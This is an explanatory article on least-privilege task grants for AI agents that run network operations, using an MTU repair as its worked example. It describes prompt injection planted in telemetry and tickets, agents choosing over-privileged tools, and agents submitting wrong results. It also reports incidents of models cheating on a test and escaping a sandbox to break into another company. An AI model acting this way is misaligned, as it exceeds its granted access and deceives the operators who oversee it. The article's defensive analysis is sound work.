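# Least-privilege authorization for AI agents in network operations and maintenance

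## Network operations agents and the access they need

Least-privilege authorization means giving a person or program only the permissions its current task requires. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on specified objects under specified conditions, such as changing one setting on one router during one night. Least privilege has been a rule in computer security for half a century, but applying it to AI agents on telecom and enterprise networks is newer because these agents have only recently begun to do engineers' work. They often do this work through accounts and tools that operators set up for engineers and scripts.

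Network operations and maintenance is the daily work of keeping a network running. Monitoring collects traffic counters, alarms and logs from the equipment. Fault diagnosis traces a symptom, such as lost packets, back to its cause. Inspection routinely checks that devices are healthy and that their settings match the design, and capacity work compares traffic growth with what the links can carry. These activities mostly read from the network, while configuration change writes to it by altering the settings that control how routers handle traffic. A wrong value can cut off customers at once. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions operators take. They review the design and weigh the impact before a change, and afterwards they run test calls, watch the traffic and check table entries by hand.

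*The requirements of Agent Lifecycle Management* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the operator China Telecom, reports that agents now take on all of these activities. For example, a network might have 400 routers with 50 interfaces (the ports where links attach) each, or 20,000 interfaces in total. One link is losing packets because its two ends have different settings for the MTU, the largest packet an interface will carry, and neither setting matches the network's design. An agent has to read a fair amount of data to find the cause, then write two values, the correct MTU on each interface, between 02:00 and 04:00, when a mistake would disturb the fewest customers.

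### What an agent adds to scripts and controllers

A script runs a fixed series of commands. An engineer who uses one to correct an MTU has already found the fault, and supplies the router names and the new value. A controller is the central system that validates configuration changes and sends them to the devices. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* that a controller needs precise parameters, such as a bandwidth figure or a queue number, and cannot work out why a fault occurred.

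A network operations agent is software built around a language model that plans and carries out network operations tasks by calling tools. *Motivations and Problem Statement of Agentic AI for network management* (Hong, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent breaks a goal into subtasks, picks a tool for each one, fills in the tool's parameters, and compares the outcome with the goal, repeating the cycle if the two don't match. Zhao and colleagues keep the controller in place beneath the agent, so the agent decides what should happen and the controller applies it.

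This flexibility makes an agent's actions harder to predict. Sun and colleagues note that the same task can lead to different reasoning and different outcomes when the model version, the stored knowledge, the runtime environment or the cooperating agents change. An administrator who has watched an agent correct an MTU once can't conclude that it will make the same tool calls next time.

### One request, from engineer to router

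An agent communicates with a router mostly through a few protocols. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) specifies the standard way for a program to configure a network device. The program opens a secure session and sends operations that read or edit the configuration. Each session has a username, which is the program's authenticated identity.

The YANG language describes the data those operations read and change. *The YANG 1.1 Data Modeling Language* (Bjorklund, 2016) defines its syntax and meaning. A typical YANG model arranges a router's settings as a tree with a branch for each interface, so a rule can point to a single value, such as one interface's MTU.

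NETCONF on its own has no standard way to restrict what each user may do. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines one, called NACM. The device stores rules for groups of users and applies them when a client invokes an operation or accesses data, and before the device sends a notification.

TACACS+ supports the older practice of typing commands at a router. The router queries a central server, which determines whether the user may log in and run a given command. *The Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) Protocol* (Dahm, Ota and colleagues, 2020) documented the protocol, which was already widely used and did not require encryption. A later standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025) runs it over TLS 1.3, an encrypted transport.

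The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common format in which programs called tool servers list the tools they offer and agents call those tools. A single tool may run a database query or a script, or give access to a controller's whole interface.

Of the credentials in use along the path, the NETCONF standard covers only the username at the last step. The earlier ones are a matter of local design. A plain arrangement for the MTU task would look like this:

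| Step | What passes | Credential in use | Identity the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to agent | The task and its time window | The engineer's own login, with a second factor | The engineer |
| Agent to tool server | Tool calls, such as "read interface counters" | A token for the agent's service account | The agent |
| Tool server to controller | Requests to the controller's interface | The tool server's account on the controller | The tool server |
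| Controller to router | NETCONF operations | The controller's account on the router | The controller |

The traffic along this path follows the workflow that Zhao and colleagues describe. The engineer submits the task, and the agent turns it into goals, constraints and a test of success. The agent then queries the controller for topology, alarms and performance data, and compares the MTU at the two ends. It writes a plan and sends it to the engineer with the intended actions, affected equipment, expected result and risks. After the engineer approves the plan, the controller validates the change and sends it to the two routers. The agent then checks that the packet loss has stopped and reports the result.

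A change reaches the router in a session from the controller's account, which identifies neither the engineer nor the agent. That account serves every task on the network, so in the plain arrangement it can write to all 20,000 interfaces. NACM applies its rules to the controller's username, so it may work as designed and still accept any change the agent requests. The tool server's account on the controller has the same weakness.

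Along any one path, an agent can carry out only the actions that every step allows. A single narrow check anywhere on the path therefore limits the agent, provided that the component making the check can distinguish this agent's task from other traffic and that no other path bypasses the check.

Proposed designs commonly give agents a second path to network devices that bypasses the controller. Zhao and colleagues allow two layouts. In the integrated layout, the agent is part of the controller and may not have a separate account on it. In the independent layout, the agent is a separate system with its own interface to the network. They warn that the agent and controller may then send conflicting configurations to the same device, and they advise leaving validation and enforcement to the controller. The digital-twin architecture of Wu and colleagues lets an agent send configuration either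 to controllers or directly to devices. *Architecture and Requirements for Autonomous Agent Observability, Control and Intervention* (ICON), by Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), puts a layer of tools between agents and equipment, but a tool in that layer may be a NETCONF client. An agent with such a tool has, in effect, a login to the router, and limits set in the controller do not apply to it.

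### Least privilege, and why an agent strains it

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege as one of eight design principles. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. This limits the damage an accident or error can do, which was a large part of their reason for the principle. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone asks how a privilege was misused.

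Under the rule, the agent would receive a small task grant for the MTU task. A task grant is the set of permissions an agent receives for one task, with an expiry time. This one would let the agent read what the diagnosis requires and change the MTU on two interfaces until 04:00. The controller's account can write to 20,000 interfaces, so the agent could write to 0.01 percent of them. The difference matters most for the blast radius, which is the set of devices, links, services and customers that a wrong or hostile action could affect.

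An administrator can bring a script close to least privilege by reading its code and granting only the commands it uses. An agent's commands can't be listed in advance this way, because it chooses its steps at run time. If the MTU values turn out to match, it may need the optical power readings, then the error counters on a neighbouring router, then a log from last week. Granting too little access stalls the diagnosis with a false denial, the refusal of an action that the task required, while granting too much leads back to an account that can write everywhere. Identity and access management systems don't help much either. Hong and colleagues observe that they centre on human users and predefined roles, while an agent's needs change with its context.

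The agent's input poses a further difficulty because a language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as text in the same input, and no dependable barrier separates the two. Much of what an agent reads during a diagnosis is text that other people wrote, such as ticket notes, log messages, and the free-text descriptions that technicians type on interfaces. One of those fields could contain an instruction to remove a traffic filter before changing the MTU. A conventional script would just copy the instruction into its report, but an agent may act on it. This attack is called prompt injection, and Sun and colleagues list it among the risks to network agents. Through it, someone with no account on the network's management systems can change the agent's steps in the middle of a task.

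Wu and colleagues argue in the ICON draft that static guardrails, such as lists of allowed and forbidden operations, assume that designers can foresee every way an agent might fail, and that agents built on language models will produce actions nobody foresaw. This argument is strong against rules that try to describe bad behaviour, but weaker against a permission boundary. A rule that an agent may write the MTU on two specific interfaces and nothing else describes the task, so it doesn't depend on predicting the failure, and it holds whatever reasoning or planted text led to the request. The rule doesn't stop the agent from writing a wrong MTU to a permitted interface. Preventing that requires validation of the value or human review.

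### What higher autonomy does to permissions

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades networks on a scale from L0 to L5, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce. At L0, people do everything. At L1, the system provides dashboards and alarms, but people make all the decisions. At L2, a person starts a task and the system executes it. At L3, the system acts on policies that people wrote in advance and reports the exceptions. At L4, people state a goal, the system analyses, decides and acts, and people intervene only if it fails. L5 is full autonomy. Zhao and colleagues report that operators' networks are typically at L2 or L3, and the agent is meant to move them to L4.

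The scale grades who does the work and doesn't cover permissions, but an agent's level affects the access it needs. At L3, the changes that automation can make follow from written policies, so an administrator can list them in advance, and an agent that only advises an engineer can manage with read access. At L4, the agent needs write access at any hour, on whichever device has the fault. In the example network, the next MTU fault could be on any of 20,000 interfaces, although each repair touches only two. Moving to L4 therefore widens the range of permissions an agent will need over a year, while each task needs about the same access as before. An operator can grant a standing permission over everything, which takes an afternoon to set up, or issue a new task grant for each repair, which requires systems that most networks don't have.

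The move also reduces human checks. The workflow in the network management agent draft has the user approve the plan before execution, and the draft's security section requires manual confirmation for configuration changes, but its table of levels has people at L4 step in only on failure. The draft is also unclear about the permissions of its fault-handling agent. One passage has the agent run self-healing operations through the controller, while another allows it to query data but not to perform service configuration. The two passages are compatible only if a repair never counts as service configuration, and an MTU correction could be considered both. If the confirmation step is removed, only the permission boundary and the controller's own validation can stop a bad plan from reaching the routers.

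### Three drafts and four risks

Much of the current vocabulary for this problem comes from three 2026 documents. The lifecycle draft (version 00, 19 July), by Qiong Sun, Runze Luo, Yu Fu and Chongfeng Xie of China Telecom, covers an agent's life from registration to retirement. The network management agent draft (version 05, 6 July) defines an architecture and its interfaces. Its first author is Xing Zhao of the Chinese research institute CAICT, with co-authors at China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and ZTE. ICON (version 04, 16 November), by Qin Wu of Huawei and five others at Huawei, Cisco, Telefonica, Lancaster University and China Mobile, describes how a supervising system should observe, constrain and interrupt agents.

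All three are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which carry no IETF endorsement. Each includes a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so the two July drafts would expire in January 2027. The IETF's *Network Management Operations (nmop) WG Agenda* for the July 2026 meeting allots five minutes to the network management agent draft and does not list the lifecycle draft. The drafts can also change quickly. The digital-twin architecture went from version 04 in May to version 06 in August.

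Agreement between the drafts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Daniele Ceccarelli of Cisco is an author of both the network management agent draft and ICON, and Huawei and China Mobile have people on both. The drafts also set out requirements and designs, not results from agents in service, so they are good evidence of what operators and vendors worry about but offer little evidence of how well any remedy works.

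The worry most relevant here takes up one short paragraph of the lifecycle draft, in which Sun and colleagues call for least privilege and name four things that go wrong without it. They don't define the four. In terms of the MTU task, they come to this:

- Excessive authorization: the agent holds permissions the task does not need, such as write access to the other 19,998 interfaces, whether or not it ever uses them.
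- Permission misuse: the agent uses a permission it really holds for something other than its task. It has write access to the two interfaces, say, and shuts one of them down.
- Invalid delegation: the agent acts on authority that nobody properly passed to it. A diagnostic agent might hand the repair to a second agent after the engineer has cancelled the job.
- Prolonged retention of highly privileged agents: 04:00 passes, the link is healthy, and the agent can still write to the routers a month later.

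A reviewer can spot excessive authorization and prolonged retention in a list of who holds which permissions, before anyone uses them. Finding misuse requires comparing an action with the task behind it, and finding an invalid delegation requires checking whether the grants trace back to a person with the authority to give them.

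## What goes wrong when an agent can do more than its task requires

Excessive authorization lasts until someone removes the surplus permissions, and the network may run normally in the meantime. Permission misuse happens at a particular moment on a particular device, and it need not involve bad intent. An agent misuses its write permission if it changes the wrong interface by mistake or follows an instruction that someone planted in a log.

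Let H be the set of actions an agent can carry out, each one an operation on a particular object, and let T be the set its task needs. The excess is the set of actions in H but not in T. For an agent that corrects the MTU through the controller's account, the excess includes 19,998 write actions for that setting alone. Narrowing the grant shrinks H towards T, which prevents misuse of the excess actions it removes. It can't prevent misuse of the actions in T, because the agent needs them for its task.

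The permissions on an agent's own account can understate what the agent is able to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (H. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the surrounding systems to do, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. For example, an agent's account might have permission only to call the tool server, while the tool server's account on the controller can reach every router. An auditor who looked only at the agent's account would find almost no excess permission.

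Excess permissions tend to persist because leaving them unused triggers no alarms. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8 percent had more privileges than they needed. A conventional workflow repeats the steps in its code, so its excess permissions mostly go unused unless an attacker takes over the workflow. An agent chooses its steps at run time, so it can use excess permissions even if no one has broken in. It may do so by mistake, by following an instruction hidden in its data, or by choosing a more powerful tool than the task requires.

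### Honest errors

Suppose the agent works out the correct MTU but writes it to the wrong interface, whose name differs from the right one by a digit. If the agent uses the controller's account, the write succeeds and a healthy link starts losing packets. If the agent has a task grant that names only the task's two interfaces, the system that enforces the grant refuses the write. If the agent instead writes a wrong value to the right interface, the write succeeds in both cases. The damage may also spread beyond the interfaces named in the grant, because when a link fails, its traffic moves to neighbouring links, which can then overload.

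In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misconfigure networks. They ran vendors' router software in an emulator and let agents read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic checks, wait for changes to take effect, and submit the result. They built 96 task templates from vendor manuals, tutorials and lab exercises, then produced 480 tasks by making five versions of each template with different addresses, interfaces and protocol settings. Four models attempted every task twice, once with a "thinking" mode that writes out longer reasoning and once without, for 3,840 runs. Each run had at most 20 turns. Hidden tests checked how the network behaved, for example whether a route used the intended neighbour, and a run passed only if it met every test.

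| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Submitted a wrong result, thinking off | Submitted a wrong result, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 65.6% | 79.4% | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 85.2% | 73.8% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The best setting, DeepSeek-v4-pro without thinking, failed 71 of its 480 tasks. The same model did worse with thinking, when it sometimes issued several actions in one turn, received an error, and submitted the task without configuring anything. Qwen3-8B with thinking submitted a wrong result in almost half its runs, which matters in operations because engineers stop checking a job once they hear it is done. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably fail less often.

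A narrower grant would help with some failures more than others. Liu and colleagues call one type knowledge deficiency. In their example, an agent had to combine several routes into one summary under RIP, an old routing protocol. It used a workaround from other protocols, adding static routes that discard traffic and feeding them into RIP, which disturbed settings the task depended on. A grant covering only RIP's own summary setting would have blocked the static routes. The agent would still not have known the right command, but it would have failed without side effects.

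In another type of failure, specification deviation, the agent changes values that the task had fixed. One agent replaced the link addresses in its instructions with its own numbering scheme. Letting it configure the service but not alter interface addresses would have stopped this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent's software check for such overwriting before it executes an action. Permission limits don't prevent the other two types. In unproductive hesitation, the agent keeps running checks until it runs out of turns, and in premature abandonment, it gives up after an unexpected response. Both can leave a fault in place, and hesitation can also leave a change half made.

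These judgements about grants are inferences, because the benchmark varied the models but not their permissions. Its pass rates also measure harm imperfectly, because the networks are small and a configuration can pass every test while leaking routes or breaking connections that no test covers.

A permission boundary can't stop an agent from misconfiguring a setting that its task requires it to change, as one successful run shows. The network had four routers, called Aria, Brick, Core and Eason, and one goal was to stop Eason from reaching a block of addresses. The agent changed how Core advertised those addresses through one interface. The change cut off Aria's access to them instead of Eason's, and overwrote a setting that the agent had made one turn earlier for a different goal. After a 30-second wait and several checks, the agent found and repaired both mistakes, and the finished network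 passed every hidden test. On a live network, Aria's users would have lost access to those addresses until the repair. A permission grant limited to the task would still have had to include that setting on that interface of Core, because the correct configuration also used it, with different contents.

Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an operations engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent may also make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. For example, after writing a bad MTU, an agent might see traffic shift to a neighbouring router and start "repairing" that router. A grant limited to two interfaces would stop the agent after the first mistake, and in a network of 400 routers this may be the most useful way it limits unintended errors.

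### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

Telemetry is the logs, measurements and traces that systems produce about their own operation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a channel that an adversary can write to, because systems record some of what outsiders send them. An adversary can therefore attempt prompt injection against any agent that reads telemetry to investigate faults.

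*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes an attack on agents used in AIOps, the industry's name for IT operations that rely on AI. The researchers sent requests that caused errors in a target system, so that its telemetry contained a plausible but false explanation of the fault. Agents that investigated the errors often accepted the explanation and chose remedies that compromised the systems they managed. The attack ran automatically and needed no prior knowledge of the target.

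The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which replaces the contents of telemetry fields that hold text from users before the agent reads the record. The approach suits telemetry because most of it follows fixed formats in which only some fields hold such text, and an agent seldom needs that text to find a fault. In the experiments, AIOpsShield reliably blocked attacks through telemetry and left the agents' normal performance intact. The tests used cloud applications, not routers, though router logs have a similar structure. Tickets and interface descriptions are harder to protect this way because they are mainly free text, which the agent may need.

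If sanitizing fails to remove a planted instruction, a narrower grant still limits what the instruction can make the agent do. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. They describe a coding assistant whose task is to summarise the open issues in one repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. They conclude that a token allowing the agent only to read that one repository would have prevented the attack.

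In the MTU task, a narrow grant prevents the agent from carrying out a planted instruction to remove a traffic filter. But an attacker can still get the agent to set the wrong MTU by planting a claim that the design calls for 1,400 bytes when the true figure is 9,000, because the task requires permission to change the MTU. A validator that checks the value against the design would catch this, provided it reads the design from a source the attacker can't edit.

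Read access creates a separate problem because a diagnosis may need the configurations of several routers, which are valuable to an attacker. Parkinson and colleagues warn of the danger of combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Each permission may look harmless in isolation, but an agent that can read configurations, read customer tickets and reply to customers has all three. If the MTU task needs no replies to customers, withholding that permission breaks the combination without affecting the diagnosis.

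Narrow permissions also don't protect against a false report. If planted text convinces the agent that a healthy router is at fault, the agent can recommend a change to that router even if it lacks permission to make the change itself, and an engineer with full access may then carry it out. The engineer therefore needs to see the evidence behind the recommendation as well as the agent's summary of it.

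### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

A tool server may offer more than one way to do a job. For the MTU task, one tool might set one value on a single interface, while another replaces a router's entire configuration from a saved file. Both can correct the MTU, but the second also undoes any changes engineers made after saving the file. Harm comes from the stronger tool's additional effects and from the checks it skips. Choosing that tool is not in itself misuse, because the agent is still pursuing its task.

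In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents choose tools with more privileges than a task requires. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of 544 scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to bypass validation. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools can complete the task alone.

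The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent calls a stronger tool before it has tried every ordinary tool. In one example, a user asks for a higher request limit on a single service in a test environment. Qwen3-4B calls an administrator's override first, without trying any of the three ordinary tools.

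Tool failures cause much of agents' use of stronger tools than their tasks require. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a version in which every tool worked on the first attempt. In that version, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 70.4 percent when ordinary tools failed. The high rates therefore apply when tools fail and would overstate the problem during normal operation. However, network agents do much of their work during faults, when timeouts are common.

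Parkinson and colleagues also found that the original measure misses many avoidable uses of stronger tools. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then turns to a stronger one, even though retrying any of them would have worked. The table gives the rates for six models without any special instruction.

| Model | Stronger tool while ordinary ones remained untried (Yang and colleagues) | Same measure (Parkinson and colleagues) | Stronger tool at any point (Parkinson and colleagues) | Task completed without a stronger tool (Parkinson and colleagues) |
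|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful on the original measure but used a stronger tool in seven of every eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which left most of its tasks unfinished. In the MTU task, this behaviour would protect the rest of the network but leave the link losing packets at 04:00.

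Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates in the study by Yang and colleagues, at 46.4 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 42.9 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. These tasks cover cloud services, connected devices and security operations, so they are the part of the benchmark closest to network operations. Because there are only 56 of them and all the tools are simulated, the figures are a rough guide to how an agent would behave with a real controller.

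Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 percent. Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the model to prefer the lowest. This cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the original measure from 38.4 to 2.9 percent, but the model still used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3 percent of scenarios.

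A narrower grant works better here than against the other two problems, because the task needs only the ordinary tools and the stronger ones can all be withheld. An agent without permission to replace a whole configuration can't do so after a timeout, whatever action the model selects. Some systems withhold such tools automatically as a task proceeds. This remedy works only if the tool server offers a narrow tool. If the only way to change an MTU is to send a complete configuration, the task requires that permission and the agent must have it.

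Neither study covers what an agent does when a system denies it permission. Yang and colleagues excluded errors such as "permission denied" from their scenarios so that the failures would give the agent no reason to seek more privilege. A network that grants narrow permissions will regularly deny requests, sometimes wrongly. It is still unknown whether agents respond by retrying, stopping or looking for another path to the router. This matters most where an agent has a direct connection to the device that bypasses the controller.

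### Incidents and surveys

In December 2025 an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported, according to The Standard, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

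Amazon disputed the report. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. According to a repost of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

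The two accounts disagree more about who is to blame than about how the interruption happened. Amazon describes excessive authorization, and the newspaper describes what an agent did with it. If both are right, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption, no matter who or what requested the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent works without supervision, because nobody pauses before the deletion. TechRadar notes that Amazon never released its internal report, so outsiders can't check which permissions the role included.

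Amazon says its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This adds a human check but doesn't alone reduce a role's permissions. A year later, its cloud division announced Greenlight, a service intended to stop agents from overstepping limits, according to Netzwoche's *AWS lanciert Tools für vertrauenswürdige KI-Agenten* (2026).

Two cases from the summer of 2026, both described by TechTarget, show the difference between excessive authorization and failed enforcement. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 was taking a test in a closed environment when it used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers. The connection was excess access, and closing it would have prevented the misuse. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given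 them permission to do this, so removing surplus permissions would not have been enough. To protect a network, the software that enforces a task grant must also resist attack.

Surveys suggest that agents often go beyond what their owners approved. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that about a quarter of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said an AI system had connected to something without security approval in the past year. Similar shares said one had accessed data it shouldn't have seen or taken an action nobody had approved. These answers don't show whether the agent misused a permission or got around a control. Some cases may also be missing, since only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

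Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than named any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio says this is because it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says organizations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

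## Working out the permissions a task needs

It is easier to specify what one task needs than what a new agent may do in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and requiring new authorization for any action outside that task. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, New Zealand government guidance on user accounts, likewise recommends starting with how staff do their jobs and which tasks they carry out.

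For ordinary software, the developer can write down the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no equivalent person, because a language model can act as many different programs and the user who types the task may know little about security. Specifying permissions is easier in network operations than in most fields because the user is an engineer, the work arrives as tickets, and much of it follows written procedures. Wang, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Heimdall*, surveyed the operator of a very large global network, where outside technicians can resolve most of the tens of thousands of daily troubleshooting tickets by following documented steps.

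### From a ticket to a list of permissions

An engineer can derive the permissions for a task in five steps:

1. State the task and its end condition. A program should be able to check the condition, for example "both interfaces have the design MTU and the link has dropped no packets for ten minutes".
2. List the steps of the work, starting from the written procedure if there is one. Include testing the repair and undoing it.
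3. For each step, write down the operation, the objects it touches, the data it returns and the conditions under which it may happen.
4. Remove every permission that no step needs.
5. Test the remaining set on past tickets.

For the MTU task, the third step produces a worksheet like the one below. The faulty link joins router A, whose MTU is 1,500 bytes, to router B, whose MTU is 4,000. The design specifies an MTU of 9,000 bytes.

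| Step | Operation | Objects | Data returned | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the loss | Read | Drop and error counters on the link's two interfaces | Numbers | At most two readings a minute |
| Compare the settings | Read | MTU on the two interfaces | Two numbers | None |
| Find the intended value | Read | The link's entry in the design database | One number | The agent cannot edit the database |
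| Look for another path | Read | Links around A and B | Link states and load | None |
| Correct the MTU | Write | MTU on the two interfaces | Success or error | Design value only, after approval, 02:00 to 04:00 |
| Test the link | Send test packets | From A to B across the link | Replies and losses | At most 100 packets |
| Undo the change if loss continues | Write | MTU on the two interfaces | Success or error | Earlier values only, before 04:00 |

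The last row is easy to forget. If a grant accepts only the design value, the agent can't restore the old settings after a failed repair. The usual alternative is to reload a saved configuration, which is a much more powerful operation.

Vendor documentation helps with the third step because one setting can depend on another. Juniper's *Media MTU and Protocol MTU* describes two limits on the company's routers, one for the IP packet and one for the physical interface, which also needs room for the link's header. On plain Ethernet, the header takes 14 bytes, so a 9,000-byte IP packet requires a physical limit of at least 9,014. If the physical limit is lower than that on both interfaces, the task needs four writes, and a grant that covered only the two IP settings would leave the agent unable to finish the task at 02:00. The example here assumes the physical limits are already high enough.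 Juniper also requires the same MTU at both ends of a link, so a grant for only one interface would not let the agent fix the fault.

Step 4 is to ask, for each permission, which step of the task would fail without it. The tool server's account on the controller may be able to restart routers, edit traffic filters and read complete configurations, but the worksheet uses none of these permissions. The first grant excludes permissions that only might be useful, and the agent can request them if it needs them.

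For the test in step 5, the engineer takes logs of the commands staff ran on earlier tickets of the same kind and checks each command against the proposed set of permissions. A command outside the set may reveal a missing permission, or it may just be a habit, since people with full access look at things they don't need. Someone has to judge each case. A permission that no ticket used is a candidate for removal, except for the undo permission, which is needed in the rare case that a change fails. An agent may also take a different route from the engineers, so it is worth running the agent on some old tickets in a lab.

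A small archive of tickets can't show that false denials are rare. If 30 tickets produce no false denials, the true rate could still be about 10 percent, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tickets. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 tickets with no false denials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides a benchmark for the false-denial rate. Before running any experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit to enforce permissions in a company should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks. The study's software, which derives permissions automatically, missed that target, denying a needed permission in 21 percent of tasks.

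### Five levels of restriction

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the task needs them. The obvious remedy is to hide the unnecessary ones. This is one of five levels at which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review that draws on 89 sources.

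The tool inventory is the list of tools the agent can see. Removing the tool that replaces a whole configuration prevents the agent from taking that action, but the tool for setting an MTU still works on all 20,000 interfaces. Surapani and colleagues count limiting only the inventory among the recurring weaknesses of current systems, because each remaining tool keeps its full power.

At the invocation level, the system checks whether the current step requires the call. Setting an MTU belongs to the correction step, so the system can refuse that call during diagnosis, when the agent is reading logs and ticket notes that may contain planted instructions.

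The argument level covers the contents of a call, here the interface and the new value. Limits at this level reduce the number of writable interfaces from 20,000 to two. Common access tokens handle this level poorly. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical token scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the agent may read or for what purpose.

The data level determines how much of a tool's output reaches the model. A tool may have to fetch an interface's whole configuration to find the MTU, but it can return only the MTU. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a filter between a long-running agent that has memory and the agents it creates for single tasks. The filter passes on only the data the task needs, and releasing more requires explicit authorization.

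The last level is delegation. If the agent asks a helper agent to analyse the drop counters, the helper should receive the counters but no permission to change anything.

### The task grant and its excess factor

Sorting the worksheet by these levels gives the task grant:

| Part of the grant | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Stop packet loss on the link between A and B by correcting its MTU |
| Tools visible | Read counters, read MTU, look up link design, read link states and load, send test packets, set MTU |
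| Calls | Reading and testing from assignment onward; setting the MTU only after an engineer approves the plan, between 02:00 and 04:00 |
| Arguments for writing | The link's interface on A and its interface on B; the value 9,000, or the interface's earlier value to undo the change |
| Arguments for reading | Counters and MTU on the two interfaces; the link's design entry; link states and load on A, B and the routers next to them |
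| Data returned | Numbers and link states, without passwords, keys, full configurations or customer names |
| Delegation | Counter readings only |
| End | The end condition or 04:00, whichever comes first |

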